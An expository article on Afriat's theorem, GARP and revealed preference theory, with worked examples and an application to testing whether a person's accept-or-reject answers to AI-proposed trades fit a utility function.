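# Afriat's theorem and testing whether accept and reject answers to trade offers fit a utility function

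## The question and the concepts it needs

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. Its central question is whether a person's recorded choices could have come from maximizing a utility function, which is a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, answers this question for a finite list of purchases. When an AI system proposes trades to the person it serves and she accepts or rejects each one, we can likewise ask whether any utility function fits her answers.

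This person is the principal. The bundle of goods she holds when an offer arrives is the status quo, and a trade offer is a proposal to replace it with another bundle, which she can accept or reject. For example, let (3, 2) stand for three apples and two loaves of bread. If she holds (3, 2) and the AI offers (2, 3), it is proposing that she give up one apple for one loaf. Her answer compares only those two bundles, so it is weaker evidence than a purchase, where a shopper picks one bundle out of everything her money could buy.

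Software already puts people in roughly this position. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent buy things for a user. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026), the user sees the seller, the goods, the total and the card, and confirms before the payment goes through. This is a trade offer in which one of the goods is money. The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* had more freedom. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed employees about what they might sell or buy, and Claude agents with $100 each then haggled for them over real belongings, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents struck 186 deals. An agent that trades for someone needs some information about what that person values, and a utility function fitted to the person's answers is the obvious way to represent it.

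### Fitting a function that may not exist

Most methods for learning what people want take the utility function for granted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat models, people compare pairs of responses, and a program fits a reward to the comparisons: one number per response, playing the part of a utility. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference in their rewards:

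P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a formal assumption that such a reward function exists, then lists ways in which people violate it. One is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call the assumption strong and note that the model cannot represent a cycle in which y usually beats x, z usually beats y and x usually beats z.

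Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a case in which a program fits a reward to such a pattern over three options. Two thirds of judgments favour the first option over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds of two to one mean a reward gap of log 2, so the three gaps round the loop would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But the gaps between any three numbers, taken round a loop, add up to zero, so no reward function fits all three proportions exactly.

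Fitting the model still produces a reward for each option. In this example, the error is smallest when all three rewards are equal, so the model predicts even odds for every pair. A system that used this result would treat people as indifferent among the options, although their judgments split two to one on every pair. The training loss would not reveal the mistake, because it is log 2 per comparison, the same as if people really were indifferent.

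A richer model does not fix this. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model's excess loss, meaning its distance from the best achievable prediction, has two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the model draws finer distinctions. The other comes from cycles, and finer distinctions tend to increase it by exposing comparisons that no single reward can fit together. Their cycles come from pooling many people's judgments, though, so the result applies to a single principal only to the extent that her own answers contain cycles.

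Some methods do not assume that preferences come from a single score. Nash learning from human feedback, which Koriyama and Liang describe, first learns the probability that people prefer one response to the other in each pair, and then looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats. Koriyama and Liang's own method moves repeatedly from a current response towards ones that people prefer to it. When the pairwise preferences do come from differences in a single score, both methods give the same result as RLHF, and when the preferences come close to that, all three nearly agree. The two methods are therefore worth their added complexity only where a utility function describes preferences poorly, which is a reason to test whether one fits before choosing a method.

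### Preferences and utility functions

A preference relation compares bundles two at a time. The principal weakly prefers (3, 2) to (2, 3) if she finds it at least as good. She strictly prefers it if she also does not find (2, 3) at least as good. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, follow the standard practice of requiring the relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that she can rank any two bundles. Transitivity means that if (3, 2) is at least as good as (2, 3), and (2, 3) is at least as good as (1, 4), then (3, 2) is at least as good as (1, 4).

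A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers. If a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves, the function 3a + b gives 11 to (3, 2) and 9 to (2, 3), so it describes someone who prefers (3, 2). Only the order of the numbers matters here. Doubling them all would leave the ranking unchanged, and the gap between 11 and 9 doesn't measure how strongly she prefers (3, 2).

A utility function rationalizes a set of choices if every choice is best, by that function, among the options available. For trade offers this comes down to a pair of inequalities:

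- if she accepts, U(offered bundle) ≥ U(status quo);
- if she rejects, U(status quo) ≥ U(offered bundle).

Suppose she holds (3, 2) and turns down a trade that would leave her with (2, 3). The function 3a + b rationalizes her answer, but a + 3b does not, since it gives 9 to (3, 2) and 11 to (2, 3). If she had accepted, a + 3b would rationalize her answer and 3a + b would not. The inequalities above use the weak reading, on which an answer shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other. On the strict reading, it shows that the chosen option is better, so ≥ becomes >.

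Three properties of utility functions matter for everything that follows.

A function is monotone if it rises whenever the principal gets more of some good and no less of any other. The function a + b is monotone. For example, its value is 6 at (3, 3) and 5 at (3, 2). If someone eats apples and bread only in pairs, one apple to one loaf, her utility is the smaller of the two quantities. This function is not monotone, because (3, 2) is no better for her than (2, 2) when the third apple has no loaf to go with it.

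It does meet a weaker condition, local non-satiation, which requires that every bundle have a better one within any given distance, however small. From (2, 2) she would gain by moving to (2.01, 2.01). The condition assumes that goods come in fractions. Every monotone function meets it. It fails for a principal who wants exactly three apples and three loaves and likes a bundle less the further it is from that, because no nearby bundle is better than (3, 3).

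A utility function is concave if the utility of any mixture of two bundles is at least the same mixture of their utilities. For example, the half-and-half mixture of the bundles (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2). The function √a + √b gives 2 for each original bundle and about 2.83 for the mixture, which is consistent with concavity. The function a² + b² is not concave, because it gives 16 for each original bundle and only 8 for the mixture. It would describe someone who wants a lot of one good and does not much mind which. Concavity depends on the utility numbers as well as on how they rank the bundles. The functions ab and √(ab) rank all bundles identically, but only √(ab) is concave.

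### Samuelson's programme and the weak axiom

The theory began as an attempt to get rid of utility altogether. By the 1930s economists had stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity and worked instead with indifference curves, which join bundles that a consumer finds equally good. In *Economica* in 1938, Paul Samuelson wrote that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". If nobody can know by introspection how utility behaves, he argued, many will doubt that anyone can know the shape of indifference curves either. In his view, the only reason to believe in the usual shape was that it led to plausible demand in the market, which made the argument circular.

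Samuelson instead started from observed choices and derived from them the restrictions that utility theory places on demand. If a consumer buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states his weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) as follows: if a bundle x is revealed preferred to a bundle y, then y must not be revealed preferred to x on another occasion.

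Here is a shopper who violates it. On her first trip an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and on her second the prices are reversed.

| Prices (apple, loaf) | Cost of (3, 2) | Cost of (2, 3) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 7 | (3, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 7 | 8 | (2, 3) |

On each trip she pays 8 for one bundle when the other would have cost 7. The first purchase reveals that she prefers (3, 2) to (2, 3), and the second reveals the opposite. Each time, she buys more of whichever is more expensive, apples or bread.

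The contradiction also follows directly from assuming that she maximizes a monotone utility function U. On the first trip she could have bought (2, 3) and spent the remaining 1 on another loaf, giving her (2, 4). She bought (3, 2) instead, so U(3, 2) ≥ U(2, 4), and U(2, 4) > U(2, 3) because U is monotone. On the second trip she could have bought (3, 2) and another apple, so similarly U(2, 3) ≥ U(4, 2) > U(3, 2). Each bundle would therefore need to have higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

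The conflict disappears if she swaps the purchases, buying (2, 3) for 7 on the first trip and (3, 2) for 7 on the second. If she has only 7 to spend each time, she cannot afford the other bundle on either trip, so her choices are no evidence of how she ranks the two.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that the weak axiom left out a symmetry condition that utility theory implies. Under this condition, if a shopper is compensated for her lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of bread changes her demand for apples exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of apples changes her demand for bread. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that he could not see this omission as an important problem. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker recovered the missing condition with a stronger axiom that forbids cycles of any length, and Samuelson then said he had always wanted a theory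 with all the implications of utility theory.

Both men assumed that an observer could see the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. Afriat's theorem needs only a finite list of purchases. It tests the list with a condition on cycles that economists now call GARP, and it shows how to build a utility function when the list passes. Beck observes that a programme meant to remove utility from economics ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

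### Why "some utility function" is too weak a demand

Asking whether the principal's answers are consistent with any utility function at all tests nothing, because a constant function makes every choice optimal. If a function gives every bundle the number 5, all options tie, so whatever she chooses is among the best available. Dziewulski and colleagues show that, without further restrictions, a constant utility function rationalizes every possible dataset of purchases. It therefore rationalizes the two shopping trips in the table. On the weak reading, it also rationalizes any series of answers to trade offers, because both inequalities reduce to 5 ≥ 5. She could accept (2, 3) for (3, 2), then (1, 4) for (2, 3), then (3, 2) for (1, 4), and repeat the cycle indefinitely, and the constant function would still fit her answers.

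A test therefore needs an assumption that excludes the constant function. One option is to treat her answers as strict preferences, which a constant function cannot satisfy because 5 > 5 is false. Another is to restrict the utility function, for example by requiring it to be monotone, because a monotone function must give (3, 3) a higher number than (3, 2).

Local non-satiation also excludes the constant function, but it helps much more with purchases than with trade offers. A shopper who could have bought a bundle and kept some change could also have bought any bundle close enough to it, including a better one, and this is enough to make the two trips in the table contradictory. A trade offer gives her only two bundles to choose from, and the better one nearby is not among them. For example, a function could assign 0 to every bundle that has appeared in an offer, as status quo or as alternative,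 and 1 + a + b to all the others. This function is locally non-satiated, because near any bundle there is another with a higher value. It also ties the two bundles in every offer, so it fits any answers she gives. Nobody has such preferences, but local non-satiation does not exclude them, so a test of yes-or-no answers has to assume more than a test of purchases does.

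## Afriat's theorem and the test for purchases

Samuelson's weak axiom compares purchases two at a time. A shopper can pass every such comparison even though no utility function fits her purchases, because a contradiction may appear only in a chain of three or more purchases. Suppose she spends 2 on each of three trips to a shop that sells apples, bread and milk in any quantity, including fractions.

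| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Price of a pint of milk | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | one apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one loaf |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | one pint of milk |

On trip 1 she pays 2 for an apple when a loaf costs 1, so she prefers the apple to the loaf. By the same reasoning, trip 2 shows that she prefers the loaf to the milk, and trip 3 that she prefers the milk to the apple. No two trips conflict. When she bought the loaf, for example, an apple cost 3 and she could not afford it. But a monotone utility function would have to satisfy U(apple) > U(loaf) > U(milk) > U(apple), which is impossible.

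### From the weak axiom to GARP

A purchase reveals a strict preference for the chosen bundle over any that would have cost less at the same prices, and a weak preference over any that would have cost the same. Houthakker's axiom, the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), rules out any cycle of these preferences, weak or strict, unless all the bundles in the cycle are the same.

SARP is too demanding for someone who is sometimes indifferent. Suppose that at prices (1, 1) she buys (4, 4) one week and (5, 3) the next. Both bundles cost 8, so each is revealed preferred to the other, which violates SARP and Samuelson's weak axiom. Yet the utility function a + b rationalizes both purchases, since it gives 8 to each bundle. Dziewulski and colleagues report that SARP is the right condition for the narrower hypothesis that she has a single best bundle in every budget.

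The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids only cycles that contain at least one strict preference. It permits a cycle in which every bundle costs exactly the budget of the previous one (*The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, 2026), so the purchases of (4, 4) and (5, 3) pass. Afriat called this condition cyclical consistency. Varian named it GARP in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), which showed how to test whether purchases are consistent with utility maximization without assuming a particular formula for utility.

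With only two goods, it is enough to compare purchases in pairs. If we allow for indifference in WARP too, by forbidding a two-purchase cycle only when one of its preferences is strict, then any purchases of two goods that pass WARP also pass GARP. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, explain when this happens more generally. They divide each trip's prices by the amount she spent, so that every budget equals 1. Suppose that, for every three trips, some weighted average of two of the price lists is at least as high as the third list for every good, or no higher for every good. Then any purchases that violate SARP also violate WARP.

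To see why, suppose an average of the prices on trips 2 and 3 is at least as high as the prices on trip 1, and her purchases form a cycle from bundle 1 to bundle 2 to bundle 3 and back. Bundle 3 costs exactly 1 on trip 3, and at most 1 on trip 2, because she could have bought it then. It therefore costs at most 1 at the average prices, and so at most 1 on trip 1, when prices were no higher. The cycle therefore contains a direct conflict between two purchases, since she chose bundle 1 on trip 1 when she could have bought bundle 3, and chose bundle 3 on trip 3 when she could have bought bundle 1.

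Any three price lists for two goods meet the condition, but the prices in the table do not. For instance, no average of the prices on trips 2 and 3 makes milk as expensive as it was on trip 1, or bread as cheap.

In 1960, David Gale constructed the first three-good example of a demand function that satisfies the weak axiom but not the strong one. *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (2022) points out that Gale's paper did not fully prove that no preference ranking could generate this function, and supplies three complete proofs. Peters and Wakker (1996), in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*, extend the example to any larger number of goods. They cite a result by Wayne Shafer that the shortest cycle can be arbitrarily long, so checking all pairs and triples of purchases is not enough.

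In ordinary shopping data, checking for longer cycles seems to add only a little. Cherchye and colleagues examined a Spanish survey with eight observations of 15 goods for each of 1,585 households. For 69% of the households, the prices and budgets ensured that WARP and SARP would give the same result whatever the household bought. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) compares WARP with GARP in household data and reports an average rate of 7.7% for violations due to transitivity.

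Someone who sets the prices can make chains matter more. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) use budgets with three goods, partly because WARP and GARP can't give different results with only two. They use the difference to separate people with incomplete preferences from people with intransitive ones. Adding many more goods does not help, though. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that violations of both axioms become rare as the number of goods grows if the number of purchases stays fixed.

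### The theorem

Afriat's theorem concerns a finite list of purchases. Let x_t be the bundle she buys on trip t, and let c(s, t) be the extra amount that x_t would have cost on trip s, compared with what she spent on that trip. If c(s, t) is negative, x_t would have been cheaper. The theorem states that the following four conditions are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the purchases.
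2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. The Afriat inequalities have a solution: there is a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase such that u_t ≤ u_s + λ_s c(s, t) for every pair of trips s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and monotone utility function rationalizes the purchases.

A utility function is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that a small enough change in a bundle changes the bundle's utility by as little as we like.

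In the inequalities, u_t is the utility of bundle x_t, and λ_s is the utility per unit of money that a little more money would have brought her on trip s. With a concave utility function, extra money never becomes more valuable as she gets more of it, so a bundle that would have cost 5 more than x_s on trip s can have at most 5λ_s more utility. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, describes solving the inequalities as fitting the purchases to the first-order conditions for an optimum, the equations that relate prices to marginal utilities at the best affordable bundle.

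The test requires no outside information about what she wants. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses the theorem for this reason, to evaluate choices without a set of correct answers.

### From utility to GARP

If a continuous, concave and monotone function rationalizes her purchases, then a locally non-satiated one does, because every monotone function is locally non-satiated.

Local non-satiation in turn implies GARP. If she buys x when y would have cost less, she could also have afforded a bundle near y that is better than y, so x is better than y. If y would have cost the same, we can conclude only that x is at least as good as y. A GARP violation is a chain of such comparisons that starts and ends at the same bundle and includes at least one strict comparison, so it would make a bundle better than itself.

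### Building a utility function from the inequalities

Given a solution to the Afriat inequalities, we can write down a utility function directly. For each trip s, take the function

u_s + λ_s × (cost of the bundle at trip s's prices − amount she spent on trip s).

Each function is linear, and it rises with the quantity of every good because prices are positive. The utility U of a bundle is the smallest value these functions give it.

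Taking the minimum preserves monotonicity and continuity, and it makes U concave. At a mixture of two bundles, each linear function equals the same mixture of its values at the original bundles. Those values are at least U's values there, so the mixture's utility is at least the mixture of the two utilities.

U must also rationalize the purchases. At x_t, the function for trip t equals u_t, and by the Afriat inequalities no other function is lower there, so U(x_t) = u_t. Any other bundle she could have afforded on trip t costs no more than x_t, so the function for trip t gives it a value of at most u_t. Since U is the minimum of all these functions, the bundle's utility is also at most u_t.

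Here is an example. At prices (1, 1) she buys four apples and four loaves, (4, 4), for 8. At prices (1, 2) she buys (4, 1) for 6. On trip 1, (4, 1) would have cost 5, so c(1, 2) = −3. On trip 2, (4, 4) would have cost 12, so c(2, 1) = 6. Only trip 1 reveals a preference between the two bundles, so GARP holds. The inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 6λ₂.

The numbers u₁ = 0, u₂ = −3, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1/2 satisfy both, and give

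U(a, b) = min{a + b − 8, −3 + (a + 2b − 6)/2}.

| Bundle | a + b − 8 | −3 + (a + 2b − 6)/2 | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | −3 | −3 | −3 |

On trip 1 she could afford any bundle with a + b ≤ 8. The first expression is then at most 0, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than (4, 4). On trip 2 she could afford any bundle with a + 2b ≤ 6. The second expression is then at most −3, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than (4, 1). Under this utility function, an apple is worth as much as a loaf until she has four apples, and half as much after that.

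Other functions fit her two purchases equally well but can predict different answers to an offer. If we raise λ₂ from 1/2 to 1, the inequalities still hold, and the function becomes min{a + b − 8, a + 2b − 9}. Suppose she holds (4, 4) and an AI offers to exchange it for (7, 2). The original function assigns 0 to (4, 4) and −1/2 to (7, 2), so it predicts that she will reject the offer. The new function still assigns 0 to (4, 4) but assigns 1 to (7, 2), so it predicts that she will accept.

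Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, warn that the constructed function can rank bundles in ways the purchases don't support. They consider purchases where, on every trip, each bundle from the other trips would have cost more than she spent. Such purchases reveal no preference between any two of the bundles, yet for any ranking of the bundles, some solution to the inequalities produces it.

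### From GARP to the inequalities

The remaining step is to show that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which uses the theorem to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, calls this step the theorem's main novelty.

The argument is simplest when there are no ties, meaning that no bundle would have cost exactly what she spent on another trip. Then there must be at least one trip on which every other bundle on the list would have cost more than she spent. Otherwise, on every trip, a bundle from some other trip would have been cheaper than the one she bought. We could go from each trip to the one where she bought the cheaper bundle, and since the list is finite, we would eventually return to a trip we had already visited. That would give a cycle of strict preferences, which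 would violate GARP.

Call this trip n and set it aside. Suppose we already have numbers that satisfy the inequalities for all the other trips. We can then add trip n in two steps:

- Choose u_n low enough that u_n ≤ u_i + λ_i c(i, n) for every other trip i.
- Choose λ_n high enough that u_j ≤ u_n + λ_n c(n, j) for every other trip j. This is always possible, because every c(n, j) is positive.

Any u and any positive λ solve a single purchase. We can solve any list by adding purchases one at a time in a suitable order, which is how we got the numbers in the example. On trip 2, (4, 4) would have cost more than she spent, so we set trip 2 aside and solve trip 1 first, with u₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1. Then u₂ can be at most −3. If we choose −3, λ₂ must be at least 3/6, or 1/2.

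Ties, where c(n, j) = 0, complicate the argument because raising λ_n does nothing and we need u_j ≤ u_n. According to Fostel and colleagues, Afriat's original proof was correct only without ties, and Erwin Diewert and Hal Varian later gave complete proofs. Those proofs may have to add several tied purchases at once, but Fostel and colleagues found a way to add them one at a time. Before solving for the other trips, they take every bundle x_j that would have cost exactly what she spent on trip n and replace c(i, j) with c(i, n) wherever c(i, n) is smaller. This keeps u_j low enough that they can set u_n at least as high.

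The replacement cannot create a new GARP violation. If a cycle uses a replaced number to go from i to j, it could instead go from i to n and then from n to j using the original numbers, so the original purchases would already have violated GARP.

### Running the test

The usual test looks for a forbidden cycle in three steps:

1. For every pair of trips s and t, mark a link from s to t if x_t would have cost no more on trip s than she spent.
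2. Whenever there are links from s to t and from t to r, add a link from s to r. Continue until there is nothing to add. The result is called the transitive closure.
3. Look for a link from s to t where x_s would have cost less on trip t than she spent. If there is one, the purchases violate GARP. If there is none, they pass.

For the trips in the first table, step 1 links the apple to the loaf, the loaf to the milk and the milk to the apple. Step 2 adds more links, including one from the apple to the milk. When she bought the milk for 2, an apple cost 1, so step 3 finds a violation.

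The standard way to compute the transitive closure takes time proportional to the cube of the number of purchases. For 50 purchases this is about 125,000 elementary operations, which a computer can do almost instantly. R Documentation describes *checkGarp*, a ready-made R function for the test.

Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, reduce the running time to one proportional to the square of the number of purchases. They divide the purchases into groups in which every purchase leads to every other through a chain of links, which avoids computing the transitive closure. GARP fails exactly when a link inside one of these groups is strict. They also prove that any test needs at least about n log n operations for n purchases.

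Linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities, can also test the purchases. The program searches for numbers u_t and λ_t that satisfy the Afriat inequalities, with every λ_t at least 1. Requiring at least 1 instead of any positive number doesn't change the result, because we can multiply any solution by a constant. For 50 purchases there are 100 unknowns and 2,450 Afriat inequalities. This is slower than looking for cycles, but when the purchases pass, it also gives the numbers for a utility function. The method of adding purchases one at a time gives them too, in time proportional to the cube of the number of purchases. When the purchases fail, looking for cycles is more informative because it identifies which purchases conflict.

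The test is pass or fail, and one small inconsistency is enough to fail. Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Only 20 people, or 13%, satisfied GARP exactly. So researchers usually also measure how close a person came to passing, for example with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

### Why concavity adds nothing testable

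If any locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes a finite list of purchases, a continuous, concave and monotone one does too. So no such list can show that a shopper's utility function is not concave. The first condition of the theorem therefore implies the last, even though local non-satiation permits strange utility functions and the functions in the last condition are about as well behaved as economists ever assume.

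Part of the reason is that some preferences never show up in purchases from linear budgets, where each unit of a good always costs the same. Consider a shopper whose utility is a² + b², which is not concave. She spends everything on whichever good is cheaper, as does someone with the concave utility a + b. If the prices are equal, every way of spending the budget gives the same a + b, so that function still fits whatever the first shopper buys. Thus no list of such purchases could rule out a + b for someone whose utility is a² + b².

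They differ in how they rank mixed bundles such as (4, 4), which the person with a² + b² never buys. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness". A trade offer can include a mixed bundle, so the equivalence does not carry over to accept and reject answers.

Concavity also restricts the utility numbers, and it is less obvious why suitable numbers always exist. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, explain that they exist because the numbers can be changed without changing the ranking. In their example, a consumer makes three purchases and ranks the bundles in the order shown.

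| Prices | She buys | She spends | Possible utilities | Utilities that allow concavity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 3 | 3/4 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The utilities 3, 1 and 0 match her ranking, but no concave function with these values can rationalize her purchases. The midpoint of (4, 1) and (2, 1) is (3, 1), and a concave function would have to give it a utility of at least 1.5. At prices (2, 2) it would have cost 8, exactly what she spent, so she should have bought it instead of the bundle (2, 2), whose utility is only 1.

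The utilities 3/4, 1/2 and 0, which Polisson and Renou calculate for her, avoid this problem. Concavity then requires the mixture to have a utility of at least 3/8, which is less than the utility of 1/2 for (2, 2). With multipliers of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, these utilities satisfy all the Afriat inequalities. Any finite list of purchases that passes GARP can be given utilities that satisfy the inequalities by making the gaps between utilities shrink fast enough towards the top of the ranking.

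This freedom disappears if a theory fixes the relative sizes of the gaps. Under expected utility theory, for instance, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Polisson and Renou note that concavity then has testable consequences.

### Indivisible goods and other limits

Afriat's theorem assumes that she can buy goods in any fraction. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example where this matters. At prices (3, 2) she buys one apple, (1, 0), and at prices (2, 3) she buys one loaf, (0, 1). Each time she spends 3 when the other item would have cost 2, so her purchases violate GARP.

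But if the shop sells only whole apples and loaves, the function a + b rationalizes both purchases. With 3 to spend, she can afford one apple, one loaf or nothing on either trip. The apple and the loaf each have utility 1, so either is a best choice. She could have got the same utility by spending 2, but the remaining 1 would not have been enough to buy anything else.

The argument from utility to GARP fails here because no better bundle is close to the cheaper one. Whole goods do not always cause this problem. For example, the purchases of (3, 2) and (2, 3) that violated WARP still contradict every monotone utility function, because the money left over would have bought a whole loaf or apple.

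Matthew Polisson and John Quah showed in 2013 that GARP is a valid test again if she can also spend money on at least one divisible good that she values, even one the tester does not observe. If she overpaid for a loaf, she would have less of the divisible good, so a utility maximizer never overpays. This result needs no assumptions about how she values the indivisible goods. The divisible good could be savings. If a tester gives people tokens that expire at the end of the session, they cannot save them, and someone who fails GARP may still be maximizing utility.

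The theorem also assumes linear budgets, but Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli showed in 2009 that GARP works for more general prices, such as a shop's discount for buying in bulk. To apply it, we calculate what each bundle would have cost under the actual pricing scheme. If the purchases pass, a continuous and monotone utility function rationalizes them. We build it as before, as a minimum of one function per purchase, but these functions are no longer linear. The result may not be concave, and requiring concavity can have testable consequences beyond GARP. If discounts lower the cost of each further unit, however, the functions are concave, and so is their minimum.

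In 2015, Philip Reny extended the theorem to infinite lists of purchases. GARP is still necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility function, meaning one that never falls when the consumer gets more and rises when she gets more of every good. But the function may have to contain jumps, as in an example that Dziewulski and colleagues adapt from Reny. The consumer buys (1, 0) at prices (1, 1). She then buys (3/t, 1 − 2/t) at prices (1, 2) for each t = 2, 3, 4 and so on.

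Each bundle in the series costs slightly more than every earlier one, so each must have a higher utility than the last, and than (1, 0). The series approaches (0, 1). But (0, 1) would have cost 1 at prices (1, 1), exactly what she paid for (1, 0), so its utility can be no higher than that of (1, 0). Utility therefore rises along the series and drops suddenly at its limit, which no continuous function can do.

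*A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps* (2025) uses convex analysis, the study of convex sets and functions, to study infinite data. It treats Afriat's theorem as the finite case of a more general problem and seeks a slightly weaker result for infinitely many bundles. A real person makes only finitely many choices, so Afriat's original theorem is enough to guarantee a continuous utility function.

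## Recording the answers and choosing offers that could expose a contradiction

If a shopper spends 8 on (4, 4) when apples and loaves cost 1 each, she passes up 44 other bundles, counting only whole apples and loaves. An answer to a trade offer gives just one comparison. Purchases can therefore conflict without anyone planning it, but someone who tests with trade offers has to choose offers whose answers could conflict.

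### What to write down

Here is a record of four offers.

| Offer | She holds | The AI offers | Her answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | accept | (2, 3) over (3, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | reject | (2, 3) over (1, 4) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 5) | accept | (1, 5) over (2, 3) |
| 4 | (1, 5) | (3, 2) | reject | (1, 5) over (3, 2) |

An accepted trade changes the status quo for the next offer, and a rejection leaves it as it was.

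The tester has to record whole bundles. Offers 1 and 2 both propose one apple for one loaf, and she accepts the first and rejects the second. She had three apples at offer 1 and only two at offer 2, so she may well have valued an apple more the second time. A tester who wrote down only the exchange would wrongly think she had contradicted herself. The function ab² rationalizes all four answers, giving 12 to (3, 2), 16 to (1, 4), 18 to (2, 3) and 25 to (1, 5).

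The bundles must also include anything that changes between offers and matters to her. If she eats a loaf after offer 1, she holds (2, 2) at offer 2, and the comparison in the table is wrong.

### When an answer shows a strict preference

Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the weak and strict readings of a choice to two traditions. Afriat assumed the observer sees one of the shopper's best options, though others may have been just as good. Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, assumed the observer sees all the best options, so any option she did not choose must be worse.

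Neither reading gives a reliable test for trade offers. The weak reading allows a constant utility function, which fits any answers. Under the strict reading, indifference counts as inconsistency. Suppose the principal likes three bundles equally and accepts any trade between them. She will trade the first for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. The strict reading then implies that each bundle is better than itself, even though her preferences are consistent.

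Charging a small fee for a trade can show that she strictly prefers what she accepts. Suppose she holds (3, 2) and $10, and the AI offers to swap (3, 2) for (2, 3) for a fee of one cent. If she accepts, then (2, 3) with $9.99 is at least as good to her as (3, 2) with $10. If she also prefers more money to less, she prefers (2, 3) with $10 to (2, 3) with $9.99, so she strictly prefers (2, 3) to (3, 2) when she has $10 either way.

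To get a strict preference from a rejection, the AI has to offer to pay her a small bonus instead of charging a fee. If she rejects (2, 3) plus a cent, then she strictly prefers (3, 2) to (2, 3) alone. The AI doesn't know her answer in advance, so it may need to make both offers, first the one with the fee and then, if she rejects that, the one with the bonus. If she accepts the second offer, the two bundles are within about a cent of each other in value, and the AI can leave them unranked.

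This takes up to two questions per pair and works only if she notices a cent. Someone who ignores such small sums will answer as if the payment were not there. A larger payment avoids this problem but leaves more pairs unranked.

### One status quo can never produce a contradiction

If every offer starts from the same status quo and no bundle is offered twice, no pattern of answers can contradict utility maximization, even on the strict reading. The status quo stays the same if the AI asks hypothetical questions about what she has now, or if she rejects every offer.

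We can always construct a utility function that fits her answers by assigning 1 to every bundle she accepted, 0 to the status quo and −1 to every bundle she rejected. This function ranks each accepted bundle above the status quo and each rejected one below it. The same construction works for any pattern of answers, so all 2^n possible patterns of accept and reject for n offers pass the test. For 20 offers, that is 1,048,576 patterns.

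Even absurd answers can fit a utility function, though it may not be monotone. If she holds (4, 4), accepts (1, 1) and rejects (10, 10), the function gives 1 to (1, 1) and −1 to (10, 10). Asking more questions of the same kind cannot expose a contradiction, because each one involves a bundle that appears in no other comparison.

Castillo, Cross and Freer met this problem in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects, as they describe in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so the responder always compares an offer with (0, 0). Castillo and colleagues observe that responders who face a series of distinct offers "can never violate GARP", so they test a stronger assumption about preferences.

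Repeating an offer can produce a contradiction. If she accepts (2, 3) for (3, 2) on Monday and rejects the same trade on Tuesday, no utility function fits both answers on the strict reading. But repetition tests only whether she gives the same answer to the same offer. She could do that every time and still accept trades that take her from one bundle to a second, then to a third, and back to the first.

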